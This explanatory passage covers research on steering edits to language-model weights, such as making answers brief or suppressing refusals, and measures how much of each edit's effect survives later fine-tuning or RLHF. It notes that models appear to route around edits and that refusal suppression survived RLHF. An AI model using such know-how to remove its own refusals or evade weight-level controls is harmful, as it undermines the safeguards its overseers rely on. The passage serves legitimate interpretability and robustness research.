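One edit made answers shorter. For its direction d, the researchers took the usual difference of averages between prompts that ask for brief answers and prompts that invite long ones. They then edited the matrices W that write to the residual stream:

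W′ = W + a × (part of W that writes along d)

If a is 0.5, a matrix that would normally write 2 units along d writes 3 after the edit, and one that would write nothing along d still writes nothing. The edit can therefore strengthen a signal for brevity but can't create one, so the test prompts ended with an instruction to be very brief.

Glass and colleagues measure how much of the effect survives with *preservation*, P. For brevity, where L is the average answer length in tokens,

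P = (L before steering − L after training) / (L before steering − L after steering)

A value of 1 means the whole effect survived, and 0 means answers returned to their original length. Values above 1 mean answers became even shorter during training, and negative values mean they became longer than before steering.

They tested two kinds of further training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it writes its own answers and learns from the scores of a reward model, which in turn learned from human preferences. After RLHF, Llama-3.2-3B had

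P = (82.2 − 54.6) / (82.2 − 53.2) = 0.95

After supervised fine-tuning, Qwen3-14B had

P = (30.8 − 26.8) / (30.8 − 17.1) = 0.29

The table gives the average lengths and P for all five models.

| Model | Original | Steered | After fine-tuning | P, fine-tuning | After RLHF | P, RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.2 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 1.00 | 54.6 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 169.8 | 85.1 | 70.2 | 1.18 | 77.4 | 1.09 |
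| Llama-3-8B | 129.6 | 76.0 | 64.3 | 1.22 | 75.1 | 1.02 |
| Qwen3-14B | 30.8 | 17.1 | 26.8 | 0.29 | 15.3 | 1.13 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 126.5 | 72.1 | 128.2 | −0.03 | 74.5 | 0.96 |

The average P after supervised fine-tuning was 0.73, but the three Llama models kept the whole effect and the other two models lost most or all of it. Qwen3-14B's P was low even though its answers grew by only about ten tokens. Its answers were already short before steering, so steering could shorten them only slightly, and a small change in length had a large effect on P.

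P also includes any shortening that the training would have caused without steering. As a control, the researchers gave the unsteered models the same RLHF, and Llama-3.1-8B's answers shrank from 169.8 tokens to 131.3. The steered version averaged 77.4 tokens after RLHF, 53.9 fewer than the control. That difference is 64% of steering's original effect, whereas P was 109%. The same calculation for all five models gives an average of 86%, compared with an average P of 103%. Brevity therefore survived RLHF well, but less completely than P alone would indicate. The published controls do not cover brevity after supervised fine-tuning, so the P values of 1.18 and 1.22 there may be inflated in the same way.

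A second edit, which suppressed refusals, lost most of its effect in supervised fine-tuning and almost none in RLHF.

### When the edit survives but the behaviour does not

Training might have restored the old behaviour by reversing the edit. To check, Glass and colleagues calculated a *vector recovery ratio*, ρ. Let s be the strength with which the edited matrices write along the steering direction, measured as the length of the product dᵀW. Then

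ρ = (s after training − s after steering) / (s before steering − s after steering)

ρ is 1 if training fully restores the original strength and 0 if the strength stays where the edit put it. For example, if steering raised s from 10 to 15 and training then lowered it to 14.98, ρ would be −0.02 / −5 = 0.004.

Across all 20 combinations of model, edit and training method, training undid about 0.4% of the edit on average and less than 2% in every case, even where the behaviour largely returned. How much of the behaviour returned was not significantly correlated with the share of the edit that training undid.

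Further training changed the weights along the steering direction 2.9 times as much as along random ones. But the changes mostly followed a different pattern from the one needed to restore the old weights, so they barely altered the edit's overall strength. By a second measure, which compared the full weight changes with the edit, training had reversed at most 0.79% of it.

Glass and colleagues infer that the models bypassed the edit, perhaps through existing pathways or new ones, but they did not trace such a route. The edit's effect could also have faded without a bypass, because the amount a matrix writes along d depends on its input as well as its weights. If earlier components learned to send a weaker signal for brevity, the edited matrix would write less along d, and answers would grow longer with the edit still in place. Later layers could also have learned to respond less to the signal.

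These explanations lead to different predictions. If the signal for brevity has weakened, activations along d should have shrunk. If later layers have stopped responding to it, those activations should be as large as before, but adding more of d should no longer shorten answers. If another pathway now makes answers longer, adding d should still shorten them, and ablating the new pathway should restore brevity. The researchers did not try adding d again after training, which would have been a simple first test.

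The results also can't show that RLHF disturbs an edit less than supervised fine-tuning does, because the two methods used different data and numbers of training steps. Glass and colleagues suggest that a behaviour returns more readily when the training data works against the edit, but they did not vary the amount of opposing data. The data cannot be the whole explanation, because in the brevity results the same fine-tuning data left the effect intact in three models and removed most or all of it in the other two.

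A steering direction can remain useful after further training if researchers apply it once that training is over. Herbster and colleagues took an honesty direction from an ordinary Llama-3.3-70B and applied it to a version trained on risky financial advice. That training had lowered the model's score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. Steering raised it to 79.4% with the target method and 74.6% with the mirror method. The direction was not applied during training, so the model could not adapt to it. An edit already in the weights is present at every training step, and the model can learn to compensate for it.
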